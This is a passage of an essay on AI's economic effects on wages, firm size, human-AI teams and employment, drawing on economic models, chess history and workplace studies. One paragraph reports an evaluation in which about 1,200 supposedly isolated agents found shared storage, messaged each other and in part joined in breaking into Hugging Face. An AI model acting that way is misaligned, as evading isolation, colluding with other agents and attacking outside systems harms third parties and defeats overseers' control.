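For most of history, an extra worker earned just enough to survive. Land was the scarce input, and the population grew until the land could support no more people, as Korinek (2024) recounts in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. After the Industrial Revolution, machines multiplied faster than people, so labour became the scarce input and its average return rose about 20-fold in advanced countries. If AI and robots can eventually do anything a person can, labour will be interchangeable with machines and no scarcer than they are.

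The path to that point need not be a steady decline. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many very small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold of difficulty that rises over time. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in the bottleneck models of Gans and Goldfarb or Jones and Tonetti.

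A few made-up numbers show how wages behave in this model. Suppose a worker and a unit of machine capacity are equally productive at any task machines can do, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. That means a 1% rise in the relative price of a task reduces its relative use by half a percent. The model's equations then give these results for each worker:

| Tasks machines can do | Machine capacity per worker | Output | Wage |
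| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 75% | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 9 | 10 | 1 |

With three units of machine capacity per worker, the wage more than doubles while machines take over the first half of the tasks, because workers concentrate on what only they can do and machines supply plenty of everything else. When machines can do 75% of the tasks, the wage is back where it started, because too many workers compete for the tasks that remain. If machine capacity has tripled by then, human work is scarce again and the wage is four times its starting level. Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks machines can do reaches machines' share of total capacity, which is three-quarters with three units per worker and nine-tenths with nine. Once machines can do every task, a worker earns the same as a unit of machine capacity, however many machines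 there are. With nine units per worker, output per worker is then ten times its starting level, but the wage has fallen back to where it began.

Wages depend on a race between automation and the building of machines, and the outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh think they might, because the brain's computing power is finite. If there is a maximum, machines can do every task within a finite time, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If there is no maximum, some work always remains for people, but wages rise forever only if there are enough very difficult tasks, and otherwise they eventually collapse.

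Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. In the first, progress is steady and there is a long tail of difficult tasks, and output and wages both keep rising at about the pace of the past century. In the second and third, full automation arrives within 20 years and within five. The economy grows about ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over a large block of work, such as office jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up, so applying the pay test partway through would give the wrong answer about the eventual outcome.

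They called the five-year version "aggressive" when they published it in March 2024. It would reach full automation around 2029, about when Demis Hassabis now expects AGI.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies where this process would end if AI could do any human task given enough computing. According to Bara's summary of his model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replicate a person's work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

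Workers can earn a decent wage even if their share of total income is tiny. If it takes $50 of computing to replicate an hour of someone's work, that person can earn $50 an hour. But if the world's computers could replicate the whole workforce 99 times over, all workers together would receive about 1% of income. People might keep their jobs and live on their pay while almost all income went to the computers' owners. If the computing for an hour of work cost only $0.50, workers' share would be just as small, but they could earn only $0.50 an hour.

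Bara objects that machines may remain unable to do some physical tasks. According to Moravec's paradox, machines need enormous amounts of computing to do things people find effortless, such as walking or handling objects, but little to do mathematics. In Bara's numerical example, output depends equally on cognitive and physical work, and replicating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. With computing capacity growing by about 22% a year, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Between those two points, labour receives half of all income. If an essential physical task can never be automated, labour keeps that half permanently, and wages rise with output.

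The dates in this example deserve no weight. Bara starts with 10^22 computing operations a year for the whole world, but his introduction gives the same number in FLOPS, which normally means operations per second. If the figure is per second, machines could do the physical work after about six years. The example also assumes a workforce of only 500,000, and a realistic number would make the date later again. The logic of the objection is sound, but it needs a task that is both essential and permanently impossible for machines. A task that is merely very expensive to automate protects jobs only for a time. Such a task also helps office workers only if they can retrain for it, alongside everyone else who has lost an office job.

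### Why a team of people can beat a better machine

These models all divide the economy into tasks and assign each task to the cheaper producer. They don't explain why people and agents would share an organisation, because they leave out the firm's work of combining what many producers do, which it may do well or badly.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds a model around this difference. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. They stress that their results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

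Each worker, human or AI, has some competence at particular tasks and some ability at coordination, which means working well with others. Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In their worked example, a firm with *m* workers and average coordination *c* has

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1).

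The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. As long as *c* is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand work over and start to pursue their own goals. Output per worker is highest where the two effects balance:

best size = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

The best size is six workers when coordination is 0.75, about 16 at 0.9, about 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99, so a small improvement in coordination raises the best size more as coordination nears 1. Above 1 there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call workers with coordination above 1 "supercooperative". Competence does not appear in the formula, so making every worker ten times as skilled would leave the best size unchanged.

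The example has 14 people. Six are coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. All twelve score 0.75 at coordination. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination.

A firm needs both coding and writing, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills. When those averages are far apart, the harmonic mean is close to the lower one. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, and so does a firm of six coders, where each member produces 5.0 units. Three coders and three writers average 5 in both skills, so their firm's competence is 5 and each member produces 13.8 units, although nobody has become more skilled. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", and it lets a group of people outperform an AI that is better than any of them working alone.

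The coordinators would come last on any individual test. Adding one to each team of six raises the best team size to seven and total output from 165 to 182. In that economy, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41, compared with the 0.70 coordinators would earn working alone. The unit is the cost of running one AI agent.

### Four kinds of AI

Firms in the model can then run as many copies of an AI agent as they like, at a cost of 1 each. They sell in two markets. In the large one, they can sell any amount at a fixed price. In the small one, the price falls to zero at 200 units. People will not work for less than 0.25.

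| AI regime | Task skills | Coordination | What happens to the 14 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average | At least the human average, below 1 | All keep work. Specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | Better than every person | No higher than 1 | Specialists work in the small market for 0.39. Coordinators manage AI for 0.48 |
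| Supercooperative | Not better than the best person at everything | Above 1 | One giant AI firm serves the large market. Specialists keep work in the small one, and some coordinators lose theirs |
| Superintelligent | Better than every person | Above 1 | Specialists still work in the small market. Coordinators have no work |

Pay falls long before employment does. When AI is only average, nobody loses a job, but specialists lose 30% of their pay because the AI's output lowers the price of theirs. When AI is supercompetent, they have lost 91% of their pay but still have jobs, as we would expect from comparative advantage.

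The supercooperative regime resembles the separate-firms scenario. A giant AI firm gains so much from its size that it takes the large market. The small market buys too little for size to matter, so human firms survive there alongside mixed ones. The superintelligent regime is less reassuring than the table suggests, because Imas and colleagues consider employment only when AI has just crossed that threshold, not after it improves further.

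The model could also explain why AI has progressed quickly on benchmarks while employment has changed slowly. Imas and colleagues argue that AI has gained competence faster than coordination, which would explain lean startups, flatter hierarchies and steady demand for experienced managers. But the capability gaps that Epoch AI found in single agents would explain much of the same pattern, so the pattern isn't strong evidence for their account.

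### Losing jobs gradually or all at once

Imas and colleagues study job losses by raising the reservation wage from 0.25 to 1, the cost of an AI copy. People can then leave their jobs in two different ways.

In the gradual case, people and AI already work in the same firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96, just below the human coordinators' 0.97, while its skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm starts with 4.58 human specialists (the model allows fractions of a person) and gradually replaces them. When the AI's skill reaches about 3.30, the firm employs no people and consists only of AI agents.

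In the sudden case, people work in their own firms and compete with agent-only firms. The AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve specialists have work until coordination reaches about 0.85, when agent-only firms become cheaper than human ones and employment drops to zero.

The formula for output per worker shows why. Each member of a human team of three coders and three writers produces 13.8 units. At a coordination of 0.80, AI copies in a firm of the best size produce less, about 12.2 each. At 0.85, the best size is about eleven copies, and each produces 13.7. The AI is still less competent than the human team (4 against 5), but the larger firm makes up for nearly all of the difference in output per worker. People and copies both cost 1, so any further improvement makes every human-only firm too expensive at once.

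"Gradual" and "sudden" describe how employment changes as AI improves, but the gradual change could take less time than the sudden one. The gradual change happens over a 10% gain in skill, which could arrive with a single new model. After AI passes the threshold for the sudden change, an agent-only firm would still need to win customers, raise money and wait for its rivals' contracts to expire. For employees, the two paths differ mainly in how much warning they give. Employees of a mixed firm can watch the share of human work shrink, while those of an all-human firm may all keep their jobs until the firm loses its market.

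These results depend heavily on the reservation wage. If people would work for 0.25, the same formula gives agent-only firms no cost advantage over human teams until coordination passes 1. Up to that point, a human team could keep its jobs by accepting lower pay, which would eventually fall to about 0.6 each. With a higher reservation wage, people would lose jobs they could otherwise have kept at low pay. A generous welfare system would have this effect by raising the reservation wage, though people might well prefer it to working for 0.6.

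The model also assumes that everyone has the same reservation wage and that all coders are identical, so all twelve specialists reach the threshold together. Actual workers differ, and some would lose their jobs much earlier than others. The price of compute stays at 1 however many copies firms run. If demand pushed it up, human teams would survive longer, as in the invoice example. The model leaves out laws, customers who prefer people and the time needed to set up a firm, each of which would slow the replacement of human teams.

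The model favours people by including only one kind of AI. Human teams do better partly because they can combine different specialists, while copies of one AI all have the same weaknesses. If AI companies sold one AI with the coders' scores and another with the writers', a firm could put together a team of agents with the same mix of skills. Developers might then never need to build a single AI that was good at everything.

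The model may overstate how well mixed firms perform. It assumes that a mixed firm's coordination is the average of its members', so mixing people and agents adds no friction of its own. If agents must slow down and explain themselves to human colleagues, mixed firms will do worse than the model predicts. Competition between separate firms would then be more likely, and the sudden path more relevant. Imas and colleagues admit that their formula for output is a little "ad hoc", and they also give a more general version with weaker assumptions.

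### How well agents work together

Economists have long asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everybody. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that most of the usual answers depend on human traits. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. Most also dislike working, so managers have to monitor them. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle train them not to shirk.

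Hadfield and Koh add that agents could give large firms a new kind of advantage. When a salesperson learns how to handle a difficult client, colleagues pick it up slowly or not at all, whereas an agent's work can become training data that improves every copy in the firm. The firm with the most agents therefore learns fastest. If what agents learn in one industry is useful in another, a few large companies might quite suddenly replace many specialised ones.

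Developers can't be sure what goal an agent has learned to pursue. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, whereas 10,000 employees would rarely all misread a contract in the same way.

The evidence so far is that agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks in various benchmarks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or failed to verify results. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Groups of agents that didn't coordinate amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. The second study is better evidence about coordination because it measures the effect of adding agents to the same kind of task, while the failure rates in the first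 may partly reflect hard tasks. Both studies tested models that are now at least a year old.

More recent evidence is similar but less stark. In work cited by Imas and colleagues, adding agents brought about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier. Agents trained as a group tend to get stuck working alone.

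During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a coordination failure, since the agents acted on false beliefs about how the test would be graded and neglected their assigned work. But hundreds of agents also organised a joint operation that nobody had asked for. Agents may already be good at working together but worse at doing so on what their employer wants, and a firm needs them to do both.

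Nobody has measured an agent's coordination on the scale that Imas and colleagues use, so how close current models are to 0.85 or 1 is unknown. A company could get a rough idea by adding agents to a project until output per agent starts to fall. If the fall began at seven agents, the formula would put their coordination at about 0.78, the human average in the example, while a fall beginning at 57 would mean they matched the example's best coordinators.

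### What firms are doing now

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, including AI startups, century-old manufacturers, law firms and trucking companies. The study's proportions therefore can't be applied to the whole economy.

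Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two companies had eliminated positions and dismissed the people in them, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an account of the study on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Another five dismissed employees who refused to use AI. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) attributes about a third of the reductions to jobs left vacant after resignations, and most of the rest to companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. Ten companies hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

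Contractors lost work sooner than employees did. Huxiu reports that nine companies cut outside contracts for software development, customer service or legal work, and that one financial firm dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. Agents may replace contractors before staff because a contractor's task is already defined. A simpler explanation is that ending a contract is easier than dismissing an employee. A study that counted only layoffs would miss these losses.

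Most of the companies were trying to produce more. Among the uses of AI whose results interviewees described, 55% raised output, 19% cut costs, and only 7% benefited employees directly, usually by removing tedious work. Some employees kept the time AI saved them for themselves. One executive found that staff would not say how much time they saved, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs.

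A projected saving can also depend on employees agreeing to do more work. One company introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules, hoping to double the number each reviewer could handle and cut the next year's hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. Managers had trouble persuading people to accept twice the workload and considered offering gift cards. Unlike the firm in the invoice example, which simply buys the cheaper hour of work, this company still has to negotiate with its reviewers to get the saving.

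Startups have gone furthest in using AI instead of staff. Six of them estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many staff without AI, but founders have an incentive to sound efficient, and nobody can check how many people they would otherwise have hired. The chief operating officer of one spends 90% of the operating budget on AI and 10% on people. Apart from trials in which agents run small businesses, companies like this are the closest to the agent-only firms in the model.

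Other evidence supports the emphasis on hiring. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that human resources executives say AI has led more to merged roles and avoided hiring than to layoffs. It also reports that employment at firms grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI for business use, mainly at those that spent the most on AI per employee. Both findings can be true, because a company can grow and still hire fewer people than it would have without AI. Growing companies may also be more willing to buy AI, or may be taking customers and jobs from competitors that didn't buy it.

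Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells the product, and a study in which customers get more done without dismissing anyone is good for sales. But it also published the finding that two-thirds of those customers hire less, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company itself now hires a smaller share of junior technical staff.

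The choice of companies is a bigger problem than the publisher's motives. Firms that tried Claude and gave up, or that have closed, are unlikely to be among the publisher's customers. The study can therefore show gradual change inside mixed firms, but it would miss most sudden change, in which a human firm loses its market to a competitor run by agents. Business registers would be a better source on sudden change because they record when firms open and close and how many people they employ.

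## Whether people and agents together outperform agents alone

A firm may pay for both a person and an agent on the same task if together they do it better than the agent would alone. A comparison of wages with compute costs misses this possibility because it treats the two as alternatives. The best-known evidence that such teams can do better comes from chess, where people have played in teams with computers since 1998.

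### Chess teams

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The next year, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men could consult a computer during the games. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

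Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs won the 2005 event, beating a grandmaster and his partner 2.5–1.5 in the final. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher, a gap that normally means the weaker player loses almost every game. The amateurs ran four chess programs on three ordinary computers. The Hydra supercomputers failed to qualify, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed the only unassisted program left. Kasparov concluded that a weak player using a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer alone, and could even beat a strong player who had a machine but a worse process.

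The people in these teams decided which lines the programs should examine more deeply, noticed where programs disagreed, managed the clock and prepared openings to suit the opponent. All of this became less useful as the programs improved. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that by June 2007 a 32-processor computer playing alone had come first among 112 entrants in a qualifying tournament. Even in those years, whether the teams led depended on the measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by computers alone between 2005 and 2008. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as a later, stronger program, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

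In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen reported that some players thought people no longer added anything in 90-minute chess games, but still did when they had a day for each move. A large tournament the next year tested the claim about shorter games. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams of people working with computers led computers playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. The teams had the white pieces, and so the first move, more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Even without that advantage, two equal sides would produce a lead this large by chance about one time in ten. A private program on powerful hardware had an even score against the teams. In a similar tournament in 2017, a computer playing alone came first and the best team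 came third.

The human contribution in 90-minute games therefore disappeared, or became too small to measure, between about 2013 and 2017, well over a decade after the best computer had beaten the best player. An employee can likewise still improve an agent's work for some time after the agent becomes better at the job.

People had the best chance of continuing to contribute in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines (chess programs). According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, 26% of games in the first world final, which began in 1950, were draws. The share was only 36% in the final that began in 1996, but reached 87.5% in the 32nd, which ended in 2022. One player lost 13 of that final's 17 decisive games (*32nd ICCF WC statistics*), and 116 of the 120 games he did not play in were draws. In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished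 by August 2026, all as draws, which *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) calls unfortunate.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) admits that one of the wins came from a clerical error. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) says that his new opening moves and long-term plans were human ideas that he checked by computer. In one game of the final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a single pawn. He thinks the engines could not have foreseen this plan, but the game was a draw.

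These draws don't prove that the people add nothing, since no engine enters these finals alone for comparison. But players who added much more than others would win more games.

### What carries over from chess

Chess has fixed rules and one clear score, and all the information that matters is on the board. An engine can therefore improve by playing against itself millions of times. Organisations have vaguer aims, and their staff know things that nobody has written down. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* describes a model that predicts, with 90% confidence, that someone will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows the person is in hospital with a broken leg should overrule it. Similarly, a clerk who knows a customer has just died should stop the payment reminder, however accurate the agent usually is. People's advantage over agents shrinks as firms give agents access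 to more of what their staff know.

People have drawn opposite lessons about human-computer teams from chess. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who thought the era of such teams had lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in the board game Go. A reader objected that we can learn little about other work from games with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess when the results favoured people.

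Gwern has a point, which also weakens Dario Amodei's comparison between chess and programming. In *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), Cowen himself accepted that the era of human-machine teams in chess seemed to be over for now. He thought people might become useful again once several very strong programs disagreed, because someone could question them about the disagreements. Correspondence players can do this now, but their games still end in draws.

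In accountancy, as in chess, a reviewer has less to correct as the machine makes fewer errors. But we can infer little from how long the chess teams lasted about how long such teams will last in accountancy.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A person who reviews an agent's decisions improves the result only if they correct more errors than they introduce. For example, an agent might decide 100 insurance claims and get 90 right. If the reviewer corrects six of the ten errors but overturns eight of the correct decisions, only 88 end up right, and the firm would have done better to use the agent alone.

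In general, if the agent is right in a share *p* of cases, and the person corrects a share *f* of its errors and overturns a share *o* of its right answers,

accuracy of the pair = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*) − *op*.

In the example, *f* is 60% and *o* is 8 out of 90, or about 9%. The table shows what happens if the agent improves and the person's habits stay the same.

| Agent's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the person corrects | Share of right answers the person can overturn before the pair does worse | Accuracy of the pair |
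| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% | 88% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% | about 91% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.06% | about 91% |

The reviewer who used to lower the firm's accuracy by two percentage points now lowers it by eight or nine. A sensible reviewer would probably overrule a better agent less often, but would then also correct fewer of its errors. If an agent is right 99% of the time, even a perfect reviewer could raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

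The case for including people is stronger than the table suggests, partly because some errors cost more than others. Chess scores don't reflect this, because every lost game counts the same. If each of the six corrected errors would have led to a $10,000 payout on a fraudulent claim, and each of the eight wrongly refused claims costs $500 to put right, the review saves $56,000 before the reviewer's wages, even though it lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%.

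The person also doesn't have to review everything. Suppose the agent marks 20 claims as doubtful, and eight of its ten errors are among them. If the same person reviews only those 20, they will correct about five errors and overturn about one right answer, leaving about 94 correct. This works only if the agent can identify its doubtful answers.

### Experiments on judging

The largest collection of evidence, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Results were worse for making decisions than for creating content. The combination did better than the best of the two alone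 where people had outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI had outperformed people, as we would expect from the formula.

Most of that AI was much weaker than today's agents, so the average is out of date. It matters more that the result depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger, because AI is now stronger at many more tasks.

The economist David Autor and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, say in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that radiologists in a study by MIT researchers became less accurate when they used an AI tool called CheXpert. However, the sentence they quote from the study reports only that there was no average improvement. Even that is disappointing, because the tool was better than two-thirds of the radiologists. They often overrode it when it was confident and right, and deferred to it when it was unsure and their own judgement was better.

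AI models also did better alone than doctors using them in two studies of diagnosis from written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff and colleagues tested 20 doctors on 302 difficult published cases. Doctors who could search for information included the right diagnosis in their ten best guesses in 44% of cases, compared with 52% for doctors with Google's model and 59% for the model alone.

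In both studies, a hospital that cared only about these scores would have done best by using the model alone. Written cases favour the model, though, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record.

Some combinations of people and AI outperform either alone. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine diagnoses that doctors and AI models had made separately for 2,133 medical cases. The mixed groups did best because doctors and models tended to make different errors. Autor and Manyika cite this study but mistakenly describe it as doctors reviewing AI suggestions.

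*Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) reports a similar result from work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients' risk of readmission to hospital. An algorithm that incorporated the experts' intuition did better than the plain algorithm, which did better than the experts. Saghafian's own laboratory did this work, so replication elsewhere would make the result more convincing.

In both cases, the doctors contributed judgements but had no veto. A rule set the weight of each judgement, which avoids most of the harm people do when they overturn correct answers. Human knowledge is valuable in such a system, but that may not protect jobs, because a hospital might need doctors' opinions on a sample of cases to build the system and then need far fewer doctors to run it.

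Averages also hide differences between reviewers. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) cite research at Harvard Medical School in which AI help improved some doctors' diagnoses and made others' worse. An employer that measured each reviewer's effect could keep the reviewers who help and stop asking the others to review. Schneier and Sanders say that mixed teams now perform best, but most of their evidence is about how to organise such teams rather than whether agents would do better alone.

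### Experiments on creating

Someone judging a case can usually only accept the agent's answer or replace it, while someone creating something can keep one paragraph of a draft, rewrite another and ask for five more versions. Even choosing between drafts can help. If an agent writes five drafts whose quality varies at random, the best will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical one. A person whose ratings correlate at only 0.5 with true quality would get about half of that gain by picking their favourite, even if they could not have written any of the drafts.

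This advantage lasts until agents can choose as well as people can. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests that they can't yet do this reliably. But in the Remote Labor Index, a second agent already acts as a demanding client, sending work back.

Adding AI improved creative work in the main field experiments. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on new product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI produced work that was 0.24 standard deviations better, and individuals with AI produced work that was 0.37 better. Pairs with AI did hardly better than individuals with AI, at 0.39.

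If one person with AI can match two people without it, a company needs fewer people unless it wants more ideas. This would benefit the person with the AI, but their partner may no longer be needed.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. In the first version of their paper, they estimated that working with an agent raised output per person by 60%. The mixed teams wrote better text, while the human pairs produced better images. The researchers then ran the advertisements online, where they received about five million views, and the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

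Neither experiment had a group in which AI did the whole job alone. Both show that AI helps people, but an employer thinking of removing the people needs to know how much they help the AI. An experiment with 244 consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem has the same limitation (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*).

The consultants had to recommend a brand and write a memo to persuade the chief executive, so the exercise combined judging and creating. About 14% of them used AI only for selected parts of the work, and they chose the right brand most often. Another 60% worked with AI continuously and wrote memos as persuasive as those of the selective users, but the AI's output sometimes convinced them of a wrong answer. The remaining 27% gave nearly all the work to AI and wrote less persuasive memos. Since the consultants chose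 how to work, the selective users may have been better analysts to begin with.

The best models in Epoch's tests produced nothing that met its standard for employees, so people must still add a lot to research and design work there. So for now, people probably add more by creating than by judging, particularly when the job includes deciding what to create.

### Whether the tools are to blame

Autor and Manyika argue that joint performance is often poor because developers built the tools to replace people, and a tool that tries to do the whole job and fails also makes a bad collaborator. CheXpert was meant to read scans like a radiologist, but it had no access to the medical histories and conversations that radiologists also use. When its reading differed from a doctor's, the doctor could not discuss the difference with it and had to choose between the two answers.

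Their other main example is from aviation. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, suddenly leaving a startled and out-of-practice crew to fly the aircraft amid confusing warnings. A heads-up display, by contrast, shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres on landings with these displays than on automatic landings. This supports their argument, although pilots may choose automatic landing in worse weather.

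In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab paper *AI should not be an imitation game*, Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson criticise most AI benchmarks for measuring a model working alone, which they say leads developers to improve what it can do alone. They propose "centaur evaluations", which would score a person and an AI together and record how much computing and human time they used. The tests would also compare the team with the person alone and the AI alone, and measure how much each extra minute of human time improved the result.

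The proposal is sensible, but Haupt and Brynjolfsson are still preparing their evaluations and have no results yet. AI companies also have a commercial reason to help people and AI work well together, since most of their customers are people who use AI in their jobs.

One of Autor and Manyika's examples undermines their argument, because the AI in it worked without a doctor. They report that doctors using AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations, outperformed doctors working alone on 30 of 32 measures. In the published trial, AMIE itself held text conversations with actors playing patients, and specialists rated it above the primary care doctors on 30 of the 32 measures.

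Better design could help people correct more of agents' errors and overturn fewer of their right answers, but the number of errors agents make limits the gain from correcting them. Design should therefore matter most where agents are still often wrong or lack information that people have. Autor and Manyika thought in August 2025 that AI would not be ready for full automation in a meaningful sense for most of the next decade. If they were right, people would have plenty of time to benefit from better tools. But agents have since made rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index, which makes such a long wait less likely for work done on a computer.

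A good test of their argument would give similar groups of employees the same model through two different tools. One tool would give only an answer, while the other would also show its evidence and confidence level and respond to objections. The test would also include people working without AI, a single agent, and two agents checking each other's work. If employees with the second tool outperformed both the single agent and the pair, and still did so with the next model or two, poor design would explain much of the disappointing record so far.

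The employer would also have to count the cost of the human time. Ten minutes from someone who earns $30 an hour costs $5. If those minutes make a report worth $8 more, the employer gains $3 by including the person. If a better model cuts the added value to $4, the employer loses $1, even though the person still improves the report.

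## Human attention, checking and the supply of future supervisors

An employer who decides that ten minutes of review is worth $5 still has to find someone with the time to do it. That gets harder as agents produce more, because the number of people who can judge the work grows slowly, if at all. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose economists studied its own workforce in 2026.

### Inside a company full of agents

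Wilmers and colleagues had access to far more data than outside researchers usually do. According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of their 20-page report, they used employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messaging patterns and interviewers' notes on job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees.

By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and 19 hours for every hour in research teams (Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*). The agent total is the combined time of every agent in sessions that employees start themselves, so an engineer who runs ten agents for an hour adds ten hours. The employee total is headcount times 40 hours a week. If employees actually work 60 hours, the company-wide ratio is four to one.

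Output rose too. Dominguez reports increases since December 2025 of 5.1 times for code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer, 3.1 times for contracts per legal employee and 1.7 times for deals per salesperson. Sales would probably have grown anyway, since Anthropic's revenue was growing rapidly. In a fairer test, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that output rose sharply after adoption. But engineers chose when to adopt, and someone about to start a large coding project may be the most likely to try a new tool.

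*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' sessions with Claude passed while the agent waited for a person. In a five-hour session, that would be one hour of agent work and four hours of waiting. Doubling the agent's speed would save half an hour, while halving the employee's response time would save two hours.

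A waiting agent costs little, because the chips can serve someone else in the meantime, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that the company wastes four-fifths of its agents. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The figure does suggest that faster agents alone would no longer speed up this kind of work much.

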